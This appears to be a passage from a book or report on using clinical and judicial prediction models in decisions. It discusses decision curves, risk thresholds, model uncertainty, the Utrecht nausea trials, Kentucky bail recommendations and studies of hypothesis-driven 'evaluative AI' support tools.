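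Decision curves can show that a model with some ability to rank patients isn't worth using. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of two models that predict prostate cancer in men with a raised result on a blood test. The first had a higher C-statistic (0.67 versus 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, so it wasn't obvious which was better. The decision curves showed that neither improved on biopsying every man unless the risk threshold was above 30%, and few men would accept that much risk of cancer without having a biopsy.

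The method assumes that doctors act on the score at the stated threshold and that there is room for every patient above it. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, drop the second assumption. They calculate how much of a hypothetical model's net benefit remains when only three intensive-care beds are free. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then carries a larger penalty. A hospital that relied on the ordinary decision curve could therefore overestimate its model's benefit when beds are short.

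### Losses that are hard to state or agree on

Few doctors could say offhand that one mistake is nine times as bad as another. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper about breast irradiation, describes the gains and losses as impossible to measure in most applications. People may not even have a settled preference to measure. Fischhoff notes that survey respondents will give opinions on fictitious topics, and that people often reverse their preferences when someone rewords a problem without changing its substance.

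The usual reply is that whenever people act on a risk, they implicitly weigh the losses from each kind of error. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not below it considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. To find a doctor's threshold, Vickers and colleagues suggest starting with risks of 1% and 99%, where the choice is obvious, and moving inwards until the doctor hesitates. They add that if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low, the model can't help with the decision.

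This is a good argument against refusing to think about losses, but it doesn't make the answers reliable. The same doctor might hesitate at 10% when asked about deaths and at 20% when asked about survivors. It is therefore safer to treat any stated ratio as approximate and check how much the choice depends on it.

Analysts call such a check a sensitivity analysis. One version varies a single number until the best choice changes. Vickers and colleagues (2023) cite a study of steroids for pregnant women who had a respiratory infection and were at risk of giving birth early. The researchers estimated a 22% risk of intensive care for women on steroids, and found that the risk would have to reach 32% before steroids became the worse option. For the ward patient with a 20% risk, the best choice changes when C1 reaches 2.25. Colleagues who disagree about whether C1 is 1 or 1.5 don't need to settle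 the question, because transfer is the better choice at either value.

When people disagree by more than that, they can agree on a range of thresholds. The 2026 study *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses a range from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert or for further tests. At the lower end, a missed cancer counts as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and at the upper end, about 2.3 times as bad. If the ward staff agreed on a range from 5% to 25%, they would agree to transfer a patient at 40% and to keep one at 3%. But the patients at 20% fall inside the range, so the staff would still have to settle their disagreement about losses for the group that the model identifies.

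The people who assign values to the losses often don't bear them. A doctor who fears blame for a death on the ward may set C2 very high, even though the occupied bed is then unavailable to a patient the doctor has never met. In Kentucky, defendants were jailed under a release cutoff that legislators chose. Sensitivity analysis can show how much differences in these values matter, but it can't settle whose losses should count. Fischhoff suggests using computers to show people which choices would follow from different trade-offs. A hospital could do this with patients and intensive-care staff before choosing a cutoff, and publish the ratio behind it so that others can object.

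### When the probability may be wrong

The calculation so far treats 20% as the patient's true risk, a use of estimates that Manski calls "as-if optimization". Suppose the doctor instead thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 15% or 25%. The average is still 20%, and with losses of 1 and 9 the expected losses are still 0.8 and 1.8, so the choice doesn't change. Finding out which figure is right has no value for this decision, because both are above the 10% threshold. If the two possibilities were 5% and 35%, the doctor should still transfer the patient without further information. But finding out which figure was right would reduce the expected loss by 0.25, because a patient at 5% should stay.

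Vickers and colleagues use this reasoning in their 2023 paper to argue against requiring statistical significance before a model is used. They imagine a statistician who can take either of two buses to catch a train. In past data, one bus arrived on time in 70% of cases and the other in 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The statistician should still take the first bus, and might collect more data for next time. In their medical example, a model tested on 600 men would avoid nine biopsies per 100 men at a 10% threshold, after allowing for the cancers it missed. A study would need four or five times as many men to have a reasonable chance of showing a statistically significant advantage over giving everyone a biopsy. At a 5% threshold, even a study of 250,000 men would probably fail to show one, and doctors have to treat patients in the meantime. The argument is convincing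 as long as the calculation includes the cost of installing and running the model, which could outweigh a small benefit.

On this view, uncertainty is mainly a reason to collect more data. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, built a model from 1,000 heart-attack patients to predict who would die within 30 days. They used a threshold of 2%, which makes one true positive worth 49 false positives. The model added 0.0006 to net benefit, while a model with the correct risks would have added 0.0011. The difference is equivalent to five more true positives per 10,000 patients, and someone has to decide whether that gain would justify a larger study.

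All of this assumes that the model's errors cancel out on average. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that a fairly weak form of calibration is enough to justify acting on forecasts as if they were true. On the ward, the average prediction would have to match the share of patients who deteriorate, both among those whose scores favour transfer and among those whose scores favour staying. If the hospital knows only that its model passes these two checks, no other way of using the scores guarantees a better worst-case result. The hospital has to repeat the checks when the threshold changes, because different patients then fall into each group.

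A doctor who sees a new kind of patient may have no probability she trusts. Suppose intensive care is nearly full, so the threshold is 25%, and she will say only that the risk is between 5% and 40%. Under the maximin rule, she chooses the option with the least bad worst case. Staying could lose as much as 3.6 and a transfer at most 2.85, so she transfers the patient. Under the minimax-regret rule, she compares how far each option could fall short of the best choice. A transfer would lose 2.4 more than staying if the risk is 5%, and staying would lose 1.8 more than a transfer if the risk is 40%. Staying has the smaller maximum shortfall, so the patient stays. Manski prefers minimax regret because it limits how far the decision can fall short, whatever the truth is. But both rules depend on the ends of the range, and the doctor may know least about those.

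The right model may also be one that nobody has considered. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes this from ambiguity, where the decision-maker trusts that one of the models on her list is correct but doesn't know which. Under misspecification, she accepts that they could all be wrong. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a rule for this situation. The decision-maker considers every possible probability, including those that none of her models supports, but gives less weight to probabilities that are further from her models. For each option, she finds the worst value of

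expected loss − λ × distance from the nearest model

and chooses the option for which this is lowest. A large λ means that she trusts her models. If λ is infinite, only the models on the list count, and the rule becomes maximin.

Suppose the ward model's 20% is the only estimate on the list and C1 is still 3. With relative entropy, a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, and λ = 20, the worst values are 2.15 for staying and 2.43 for a transfer, so the patient stays. With λ = 10 they are 2.56 and 2.47, so the patient is transferred. The doctor with λ = 10 is more cautious, and in effect judges staying as if the risk were 38% and a transfer as if it were 16%.

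If the 20% was right, this caution raises the expected loss for each such patient by 0.6, from 1.8 for staying to 2.4 for a transfer. The data don't determine λ either, so the doctor must judge how far she trusts the model. The rule is also the most cautious in its family. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* describes alternatives for people who worry that all their models are wrong but don't want to assume the worst about which one is closest to the truth.

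It is also unclear whether caution favours a transfer. The calculation allows for the ward patient's risk being underestimated, but it assumes that the loss to whoever else might need the bed is known and fixed at 3. If that loss could also be greater than estimated, a doctor who planned for the worst might keep the last bed free.

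## Showing a risk or recommending an action

Someone has to compare the ward patient's 20% risk with a threshold. If the screen shows only the risk, the doctor makes the comparison at the bedside for that one patient, taking into account the beds free that night. If the screen also shows a recommendation to transfer, someone has already made the comparison for every patient who scores 20%. In theory, a doctor who knew the hospital's threshold would gain nothing from the recommendation, because she could work it out from the risk. But studies in a Dutch hospital and in Kentucky's courts suggest that recommendations still change decisions, for different reasons in each setting.

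### One nausea model in two formats

The Dutch studies used the Utrecht nausea model. Anaesthetists can lower a patient's risk of nausea and vomiting by giving up to three preventive drugs, or by using an intravenous anaesthetic instead of a gas. Guidelines recommend doing more for patients at higher risk, because the drugs cost money and can have side effects.

Between March 2006 and December 2007, the Utrecht team tested the assistive format in a randomized trial with 79 physicians, who together treated 12,032 patients. The team randomized physicians rather than patients because seeing the predicted risk for some patients might make a physician better at guessing it for others. Half of the physicians saw each patient's risk on screen throughout the operation, without any advice on what to give. They also attended teaching sessions about the model and, after a year, received an email comparing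 the nausea rate among their own patients with the hospital's. The other physicians worked as usual. The analysis included only the 57 physicians who had treated at least 50 patients each, and their 11,613 patients.

The physicians who saw the predicted risks gave preventive treatment at about twice the rate of their colleagues (rate ratio 2.0, 95% CI 1.6–2.4) and matched it more closely to the risk. Yet 41% of their patients felt sick, vomited or needed a rescue drug within 24 hours, compared with 43% in the other group (odds ratio 0.97, 95% CI 0.87–1.10, where 1 means no difference). The team had designed the trial to detect a fall of ten percentage points, and even the favourable end of the interval corresponds to a fall of only three or four points from 43%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit, but it can't exclude a small one. About 30% of patients had incomplete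 follow-up, so the team estimated their outcomes statistically. An analysis of the complete records gave much the same answer.

Kappen and colleagues could not tell whether the failure came from the model ranking patients too poorly, the drugs working less well than in earlier trials, or the physicians changing their behaviour too little. Most physicians used only two of the four available measures, even for high-risk patients. A benefit was also harder to show because physicians in the comparison group already gave more treatment to higher-risk patients without seeing predicted risks.

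In *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model*, the same team (Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) then compared 1,483 inpatients treated before and after the screen began to recommend treatment as well as show the risk. With the recommendations, patients at higher risk received 0.5 more preventive drugs on average (95% CI 0.4–0.6). This time nausea fell, with an odds ratio of 0.60 (95% CI 0.43–0.83) overall and 0.45 (95% CI 0.28–0.72) for high-risk patients. If 43% of patients would otherwise have been sick, an odds ratio of 0.60 would lower that to about 31%.

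The recommendation may not explain the whole difference, because the second study was not randomized and anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. Of the 42 attending physicians in the second study, 34 had been in the earlier trial and had received its results. They knew that their patients were often sick and that the extra drugs had not helped, which might have made them treat more aggressively with or without advice. The patients also differed, because the earlier trial had included people who went home the same day.

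Nausea also fell more than expected from the extra drugs. In earlier trials each drug reduced nausea by roughly 30%, so half a drug more should reduce it by about 15%, but it fell from 43% to 31%, a reduction of more than a quarter. The confidence interval includes the smaller effect. Kappen and colleagues argue that the recommendation probably caused the improvement, because both the treatment and the benefit increased most for the patients at highest risk. Their conclusion that the recommendation helped seems reasonable, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. A trial that randomly assigned physicians to one format or the other would be a better test.

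### Why a bare probability was hard to use

After the first trial, the team asked the physicians how they had used the predicted risks, through interviews with eight of them and a survey that 53 of the 57 completed (Kappen, van Loon and colleagues, 2015, *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice*). The physicians who had seen the risks said they used them but couldn't explain how. One had consulted them for a while when deciding whether to give a drug, then gradually stopped, and didn't know why.

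Part of the difficulty was that the physicians had always made this decision from an overall impression of the patient rather than by calculation, so a figure of 60% had no obvious place in it. To use the figure, they had to stop and reason explicitly during an operation, when they had more dangerous problems to watch for. Several regarded nausea as a side effect of anaesthesia that didn't deserve much attention.

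They also pointed out that the model predicted the risk of nausea but did not account for the harm a preventive drug might do. Dexamethasone, for example, can be a poor choice for someone with diabetes. One physician wanted to know which factors had produced a patient's score, reasoning that a doctor must find the cause of a problem before treating it.

Physicians who had seen the probabilities alone were more interested in a recommendation than those who had not. The comparison group tended to think a number would be enough, mostly as a reminder. This suggests people may underestimate how hard a probability is to use until they have tried, which would be a problem for hospitals that choose a format by asking staff in advance. Both groups wanted to keep the final say, and one physician had nothing against advice "as long as it does not become compulsory".

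The interviews make it plausible that the trial's results were disappointing because using a probability takes effort, but they don't establish it. The physicians were looking back over almost two years, and the team decided to compare the groups' preferences only after the interviews had suggested a difference. Physicians with a more favourable attitude to preventing nausea didn't give more preventive drugs than the others, so persuading doctors that the problem matters might not have been enough. Kappen and colleagues also couldn't tell whether combining the number with clinical experience was too much work or whether the physicians didn't know how to do it. Training might help physicians who didn't know how, but it would do little to reduce the work.

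### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In Utrecht, the period and, somewhat, the mix of patients changed along with the recommendation. Kentucky's bail law came closer to changing only the recommendation. From March 2011 to June 2013, the state scored defendants with the same 12 questions, reproduced in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, enough by itself to make a defendant "moderate" risk. Until June 2011, the court officer on the phone could tell the judge the risk level but didn't have to. The new law required the officer to report it and added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

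Albright uses about 131,000 cases from this period to estimate the recommendation's effect. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright leaves those offences out. Otherwise, a change in the mix of defendants might have looked like a change in how judges made decisions.

One method, difference-in-differences, compares the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants. If judges had become more lenient that summer for an unrelated reason, both groups should have benefited. Low- and moderate-risk defendants, the group with the recommendation, started with a 31% rate of release without money bail. Their rate rose by about 15 percentage points more than the rate for high-risk defendants, who saw no similar increase.

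The other method, which economists call a difference-in-discontinuities design, uses only defendants close to the cutoff. After the law took effect, defendants just below the 14-point cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get release without money bail than those just above it. The recommendation can't account for the whole gap, because judges were also told that defendants below the cutoff were "moderate" risk and those above it "high", and defendants just above it were more likely to have a felony conviction. But those differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

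However, some judges may have paid no attention to the risk levels until the law required the officer to read them out, so for them the prediction and the recommendation were both new. Albright estimates how common this was from the boundary between "low" and "moderate", where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Being on the lower side of that boundary raised a defendant's chance of release by 9.9 percentage points after the law and by 7.9 before it. If judges react to a label the same way whenever they hear it, they were using the labels in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9/9.9).

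In the other 20% of cases, the label was new. At the higher cutoff, the label could change the rate of release without money bail by at most 8.1 points when a judge used it (6.5/0.8), so its new use in 20% of cases explains at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation by itself therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cutoff were released without money bail, so Albright describes the effect as a 30–40% increase.

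The 80% figure is rough, because it depends on less than three months of cases from before the law and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 is not statistically significant. Albright therefore adds a check that doesn't rely on that figure, looking at people charged with misdemeanours who had scored no points. A judge hardly needs a label to see that these defendants are low risk, yet their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Together, these results make it hard to argue that the judges were only responding to new information about risk.

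### Who takes the blame

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made one kind of mistake less damaging to the judge. When a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake and who made it, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. McKay notes that lenders likewise never learn whether an applicant they turned down would have repaid. This gives decision-makers a reason to be stricter than they would be if both mistakes were equally visible.

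A simple version of Albright's model shows how advice can change a judge's decision without changing the estimated risk. Suppose that half of the defendants who get money bail can't pay and stay in jail. A judge assigns a loss of 1 to jailing someone and a loss of 4 to taking the blame for a bad release. The average loss is then 0.5 for setting money bail and 4 multiplied by the risk of misconduct for release, so the judge releases defendants whose risk is below 12.5%. If the judge can say that the legislature recommended release, and this halves the loss from blame, the cutoff rises to 25%, and the judge now releases a defendant with a 20% risk.

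Some anecdotal evidence supports this account. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after someone released on low bail killed people, a district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail didn't fit the defendant's risk assessment.

But the Kentucky data would look much the same under other explanations. Some judges may have followed the recommendation to avoid having to give a reason. Others may have thought that an elected legislature was entitled to decide how lenient the courts should be. The explanation matters to anyone designing such a system, because a hospital could remove a box that asks doctors for a reason more easily than it could remove their fear of blame.

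Recommendations seem to influence decisions even when they are wrong. Albright cites research on American sentencing guidelines which found that arithmetical errors in the recommended sentence affected the sentence judges imposed. Releases from US immigration detention fell by half after officials removed release recommendations from a risk tool, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time. When researchers found racial bias in an American healthcare algorithm, its developer replied that the recommendation was only one of many pieces of information available to doctors. This is a weak defence, because the Kentucky judges also had plenty of other information and the recommendations still influenced them.

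### Advice that changes preferences

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, turn this idea into a general model. They assume that a mistake costs the decision-maker more when it goes against the advice. If the software advises a transfer, for example, and the doctor keeps the patient on the ward, she suffers an extra loss D if the patient deteriorates. Her action threshold then falls from C1/(C1 + C2) to

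C1 / (C1 + C2 + D)

With the earlier losses of 1 and 9 and an extra loss of 9, the threshold falls from 10% to about 5%. Suppose the doctor examines the patient, decides that the fast pulse is due to pain, and puts the risk at 7% after taking the software's advice into account. The expected loss is 0.63 if the patient stays and 0.93 if the patient is transferred, so the patient should stay. But the doctor would face an inquiry if things went wrong, and so orders the transfer.

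The opposite can happen when the software advises keeping the patient on the ward. If a needless transfer against this advice adds 1 to the doctor's loss, her threshold rises to 2/11, or about 18%. She would then keep a patient whose risk she put at 15%, even though that patient should be transferred.

The extra loss may come from audits, lawsuits or bad publicity, but McLaughlin and Spiess show that it can also come from ordinary psychology. In prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, people compare outcomes with a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If doctors take the advised action as their reference point and weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, the extra losses are exactly the 9 and 1 in the ward example. Doctors might therefore follow advice too often even in a hospital that never blamed anyone.

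In this model, advice improves the doctor's decisions by giving her information, but it also shifts her threshold, which makes them worse because she ignores some of what only she knows. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this tradeoff with an artificial case. The doctor and the software each receive a separate number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the patient deteriorates if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The table applies the ward's losses of 1 and 9 to this case. In the last three rows, the software advises a transfer whenever its number is above 0.5.

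| Arrangement | Average loss per patient |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone, or software alone | 0.45 |
| Advised doctor who gives the advice its proper weight | 0.225 |
| Advised doctor for whom mistakes against the advice count double | 0.236 |
| Advised doctor who always follows the advice | 1.25 |

Moderate reluctance to go against the advice does little harm here, because the information helps far more than the distortion hurts. Complete obedience is much worse than having no software at all, because the best cutoff for advice is different from the best cutoff for automatic decisions. Software that decided alone should transfer any patient whose number is above 0.1, because missing a deterioration is so harmful. The best cutoff for advice is 0.5, which splits the patients into two equal groups and so gives the doctor as much information as a yes or no can. With that cutoff, the doctor has to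 allow for the harm of a missed deterioration herself, and she doesn't if she simply obeys. A hospital therefore has to know how its doctors will respond before it can choose the cutoff, since a good cutoff for advice may be a terrible one for binding use.

### Saying nothing in doubtful cases

McLaughlin and Spiess recommend giving one kind of advice less often if doctors are too reluctant to go against it. They also suggest adding a "don't know" output for cases where the best action is least certain, which one sepsis algorithm already has. In the artificial case, the software could advise staying when its number was below one third, advise a transfer above two thirds, and give no advice in between. This would reduce the loss from 0.225 to 0.15 even for a doctor who gave advice its proper weight, since three possible messages contain more information than two. It would also help a doctor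 who worried about blame, because in the middle range she would have no advice to go against. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if receiving no advice puts no pressure on the doctor, some way of giving advice with a neutral option always does at least as well as the better of the doctor alone and the software alone.

Showing a probability without advice may not solve the problem, because a doctor may still read a high score as an instruction to act and expect a later investigator to do the same. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore consider withholding scores close to the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the ward screen might show no score for any patient between 8% and 12%. The doctor would know only that the risk was around 10%, and would have to rely on her own examination.

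Withholding the score would sometimes lead to worse decisions by doctors who would have felt no pressure from it. The argument for withholding it is also purely theoretical. A hospital would first need to measure how strongly scores were distorting its doctors' decisions. It might also struggle to explain to a family why it had calculated a score and then hidden it.

In Utrecht, showing doctors the probability alone did little for patients, and nausea fell after the team added a recommendation. This conflicts with the model, which implies that the hospital should leave the recommendation out. In the model, a doctor who can already see the probability learns nothing new from a recommendation, which can only distort her choice.

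The disagreement comes from the model's assumptions. In the model, the doctor turns a probability into a decision without effort and agrees with the hospital about how bad each mistake is. The Utrecht physicians found it difficult to turn a probability into a decision, and a recommendation did this for them. Kentucky's judges may have found it easy, but they seem to have weighed the mistakes differently from the legislature. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that when the decision-maker and the designer disagree in this way, pressure to follow the advice may improve decisions from the designer's point of view. Whether decisions improve for anyone else depends on whether the designer's values are better than the judge's.

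### Choosing a format

A recommendation is most useful for decisions that people make often and without much deliberation. Preventing nausea is a good example because the treatment is cheap, the cases are fairly similar and the anaesthetist is usually focused on something else. A recommendation also makes sense when someone with the proper authority has decided how bad each mistake is and wants many people to apply the same standard. But the advice can influence people whether or not the standard is good. If Kentucky's legislators had chosen a stricter cutoff, the judges might well have followed that advice too.

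A probability without a recommendation is better when the losses vary from case to case and the user has information about them that the software lacks. An anaesthetist can see that a patient has diabetes, and a ward doctor may know that the last free bed is about to go to someone else. Showing only the probability also makes it easier for users to act on private information about the risk itself, which they may suppress if they fear the consequences of going against a recommendation. Kappen and colleagues think that probabilities alone can work where staff already reason about risk, because a new number then requires little extra effort. They suggest checking whether staff reason this way before choosing a format, for example with a small survey, though the Utrecht interviews suggest that letting people try both formats would be wiser.

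Some objections to advice apply only when the advice is crude or unexplained. Software could raise its threshold as intensive care fills up and show the threshold next to the prediction. A message such as "20%; transfer advised above 10% tonight" would let a doctor see whether she disagrees about the risk or about the losses used to set the threshold. Kappen and colleagues also recommend telling physicians which factors are in the model, so that they know what it leaves out. Alternatively, a tool can present the evidence for and against each option without recommending one.

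A hospital doesn't have to use one format for every patient. If the ward staff can agree only that the right threshold lies between 5% and 25%, the screen could advise a transfer when the risk is above 25%, advise staying on the ward when it is below 5%, and show only the number in between. It would then give no advice for the patient at 20%. The doctor would have to decide for herself in the cases where she would most like some help, but the hospital has no agreed answer to give her.

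## Giving evidence on the user's own hypotheses

A doctor who gets no advice about the patient at 20% may still want help working out what is wrong. Suppose the doctor thinks a serious infection or pain could be causing the patient's fast pulse. A tool could show her which findings support each explanation and which count against it, and leave the conclusion to her. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes this kind of hypothesis-driven support and calls it "evaluative AI".

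Miller compares two imaginary friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always tells you which option is best and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described them at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But the Utrecht physicians' interest in recommendations suggests that people may want something different once they have to use a tool at work.

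### The argument from how people reason

Miller distinguishes between judging the case and judging the tool. If the screen shows "serious infection", the doctor has to work out both what explains the patient's symptoms and why the software gave that answer. Most AI explanations help her understand the software, for example by listing the inputs that raised the score. But her main question is about the patient, and to answer it she needs evidence about infection and pain.

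She still has to judge the tool to some extent, because if it is reading the wrong fields, its evidence will be as unreliable as its recommendations.

The argument draws on abductive reasoning, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for working back from a surprising observation to an explanation. The doctor notices the fast pulse, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence for and against each, and settles on one until new facts make her reconsider. A recommendation gives her a conclusion before she has gone through these steps. Miller thinks this encourages people to fixate on the recommended answer, or to ignore it because they can't connect it to their own reasoning.

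Miller also relies on the Data/Frame theory, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed from studies of experts at work. A frame is a working account of the situation, such as "this patient has an infection". The expert uses it to decide which data to look for, and may then have to change the frame to fit the data. Experts use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few frames, then check them one by one.

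In a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to show people evidence against their favoured explanation, which they may not look for on their own. However, the study doesn't show that software can get trainees who fixate to test their ideas.

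Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore the options and a human is accountable for the result. Diagnosing an unusual illness fits these conditions well, but preventing nausea after routine operations doesn't. Miller accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made at scale or under time pressure.

He also expects the approach to require more mental effort, which people tend to avoid. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, makes the same point. Even with good evidence about the diagnosis, the doctor still needs a threshold for deciding when to act.

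### Calculating the weight of evidence

To build such a tool, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a finding x, it is

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Its logarithm is the weight, which is positive if the finding supports the hypothesis and negative if the finding counts against it. The base only sets the unit. The table uses base 2, so each point doubles the odds. The percentages are invented.

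| Finding | Share of patients with a serious infection | Share of other patients | Likelihood ratio | Weight for infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pulse | 60% | 30% | 2 | +1 |
| Fever | 60% | 15% | 4 | +2 |
| Normal lactate (a blood test) | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | −1 |

The weights add up to +2, so together the findings are four times as probable if the patient has an infection as if they don't. The probability of infection also depends on how common infections are among such patients. If the doctor had put the chance at 20% before seeing the findings, they would raise it to 50%.

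Adding the weights is correct only if the findings are independent, both among infected patients and among uninfected ones. That is unlikely here, because fever speeds up the pulse. Suppose 80% of patients with a fever have a fast pulse, whether or not they have an infection. Once the doctor knows about the fever, the fast pulse is no further evidence of infection. The correct total is then +1, and the probability of infection is 33% instead of 50%. A tool can avoid this mistake by calculating each weight given the findings already counted, but it then needs enough data to estimate how findings occur together. In their experiments, Le and colleagues used a simple model that assumes independence.

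They also suggest multiplying each weight by a factor for how important the user considers the finding. Dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion might have a high weight by accident, and a doctor who knew it was irrelevant could set its factor to zero. Users can then add knowledge that the model lacks, but they can also discount any finding that conflicts with the answer they prefer.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a skin-cancer tool in which the user uploads a magnified image and picks one of seven diagnoses. The tool then shows features of the image, such as irregular pigmentation, with the weight of each for or against that diagnosis. On 140 test images, the best versions produced this evidence while remaining about as accurate as the ordinary neural network they were built from. No doctors took part in the test. In one version the features have numbers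 instead of names, so users have to work out from example images what "Feature 3" is.

### House prices and incomes

Le and colleagues tested their approach on 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, and another saw the same evidence with the prediction hidden. A third, the hypothesis-driven group, saw evidence for and against all three price levels but no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

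| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability people gave and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so a lower score is better. The hypothesis-driven group had the best score and took no longer than the others. Its members agreed with wrong predictions about 21 percentage points less often than people who saw the prediction, and rejected correct ones about 7 points more often.

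This trade-off is worthwhile when the model is wrong half the time, but few people would use such a model. If the same rates applied to a model that was right 90% of the time, people would accept about two fewer wrong predictions and reject six more right ones per 100 decisions. The two effects would cancel out at an accuracy of about 76%. This calculation also overstates the benefit of the hypothesis-driven approach, because someone who rejects a wrong prediction can still pick another wrong price. People might well behave differently with a better model, so a hospital with an accurate one can't assume that it would see the same benefit.

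In a separate experiment, 95 people did the same task and explained their choices in writing. Those in the hypothesis-driven group mentioned the model's evidence more often than the others did. But the evidence for one expensive house misleadingly pointed to a medium price, and everyone in that group chose medium, even though the model's recommendation was hidden from them.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less favourable result. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. Some participants worked without the model, while others saw its probability, its evidence or both. The evaluative AI group could click to see the evidence for and against a high income.

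The evaluative AI group had the worst average Brier score, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people working alone and 0.173 for those who saw only the model's probability. Someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25. The differences were not statistically significant, and because each person made only four estimates, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction. The evaluative AI group took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people working alone, and only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence in every round.

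The number of possible answers in each task may matter. With two possible answers, any evidence for one is equally strong evidence against the other, so a tool that covers both adds little to an ordinary explanation of the prediction. With three prices, people could see that two had similar support, and some participants said this made them less certain. Le and colleagues also showed the evidence automatically, so their participants couldn't skip it by not clicking. Kornowicz also notes that the income model was not much better than the participants, 44% of whom beat it when working alone.

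### How much evidence people require

Two tools can lead to the same accuracy but different mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for such differences using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they require before saying yes. Its two measures are

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

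H is the hit rate, the share of real cases that a person says yes to, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of other cases that they say yes to. Z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1.

Suppose one ward doctor transfers 84% of the patients who will deteriorate and 16% of those who won't. Her d′ is 2 and her c is 0. A colleague transfers 93% of the first group and 31% of the second, which convert to z-scores of about 1.5 and −0.5. His d′ is also 2, and his c is −0.5. The two doctors are equally good at telling the groups apart, but he requires less evidence before ordering a transfer, so he misses fewer patients who will deteriorate and orders more needless transfers.

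Benk and Miller gave 290 people 20 word puzzles each, ten with feedback and then ten without. Each puzzle had 16 words, some misleading, and participants had to say whether a particular theme was present. The researchers prepared the AI's output in advance with GPT-4 so that it was right 70% of the time. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation, one with nothing else, one with an explanation and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. The hypothesis-driven group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

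Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation said yes on weaker evidence than people who had no AI, even when they could explore alternatives. Their criterion was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.34 lower when it came with an explanation, and 0.21 lower when it came with tools for exploring alternatives. In the hypothesis-driven group, the criterion was 0.09 lower than with no AI, which was not a significant difference.

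That last result doesn't show that hypothesis-driven support leaves people's standards unchanged. The reported standard error of 0.06 implies a 95% interval from about −0.21 to 0.03, which includes the 0.19 drop seen with recommendations alone.

A lower criterion isn't necessarily worse either, although Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". Participants without AI were reluctant to say that a theme was present. If doctors were equally reluctant to transfer patients, and a missed deterioration was nine times as bad as a needless transfer, a hospital might want them to require less evidence. But the shift could happen without anyone choosing it, and a hospital that measured only accuracy wouldn't notice.

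The hypothesis-driven group also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. The extra time might be acceptable for a difficult diagnosis, but it would add up for a doctor with 30 patients to see.

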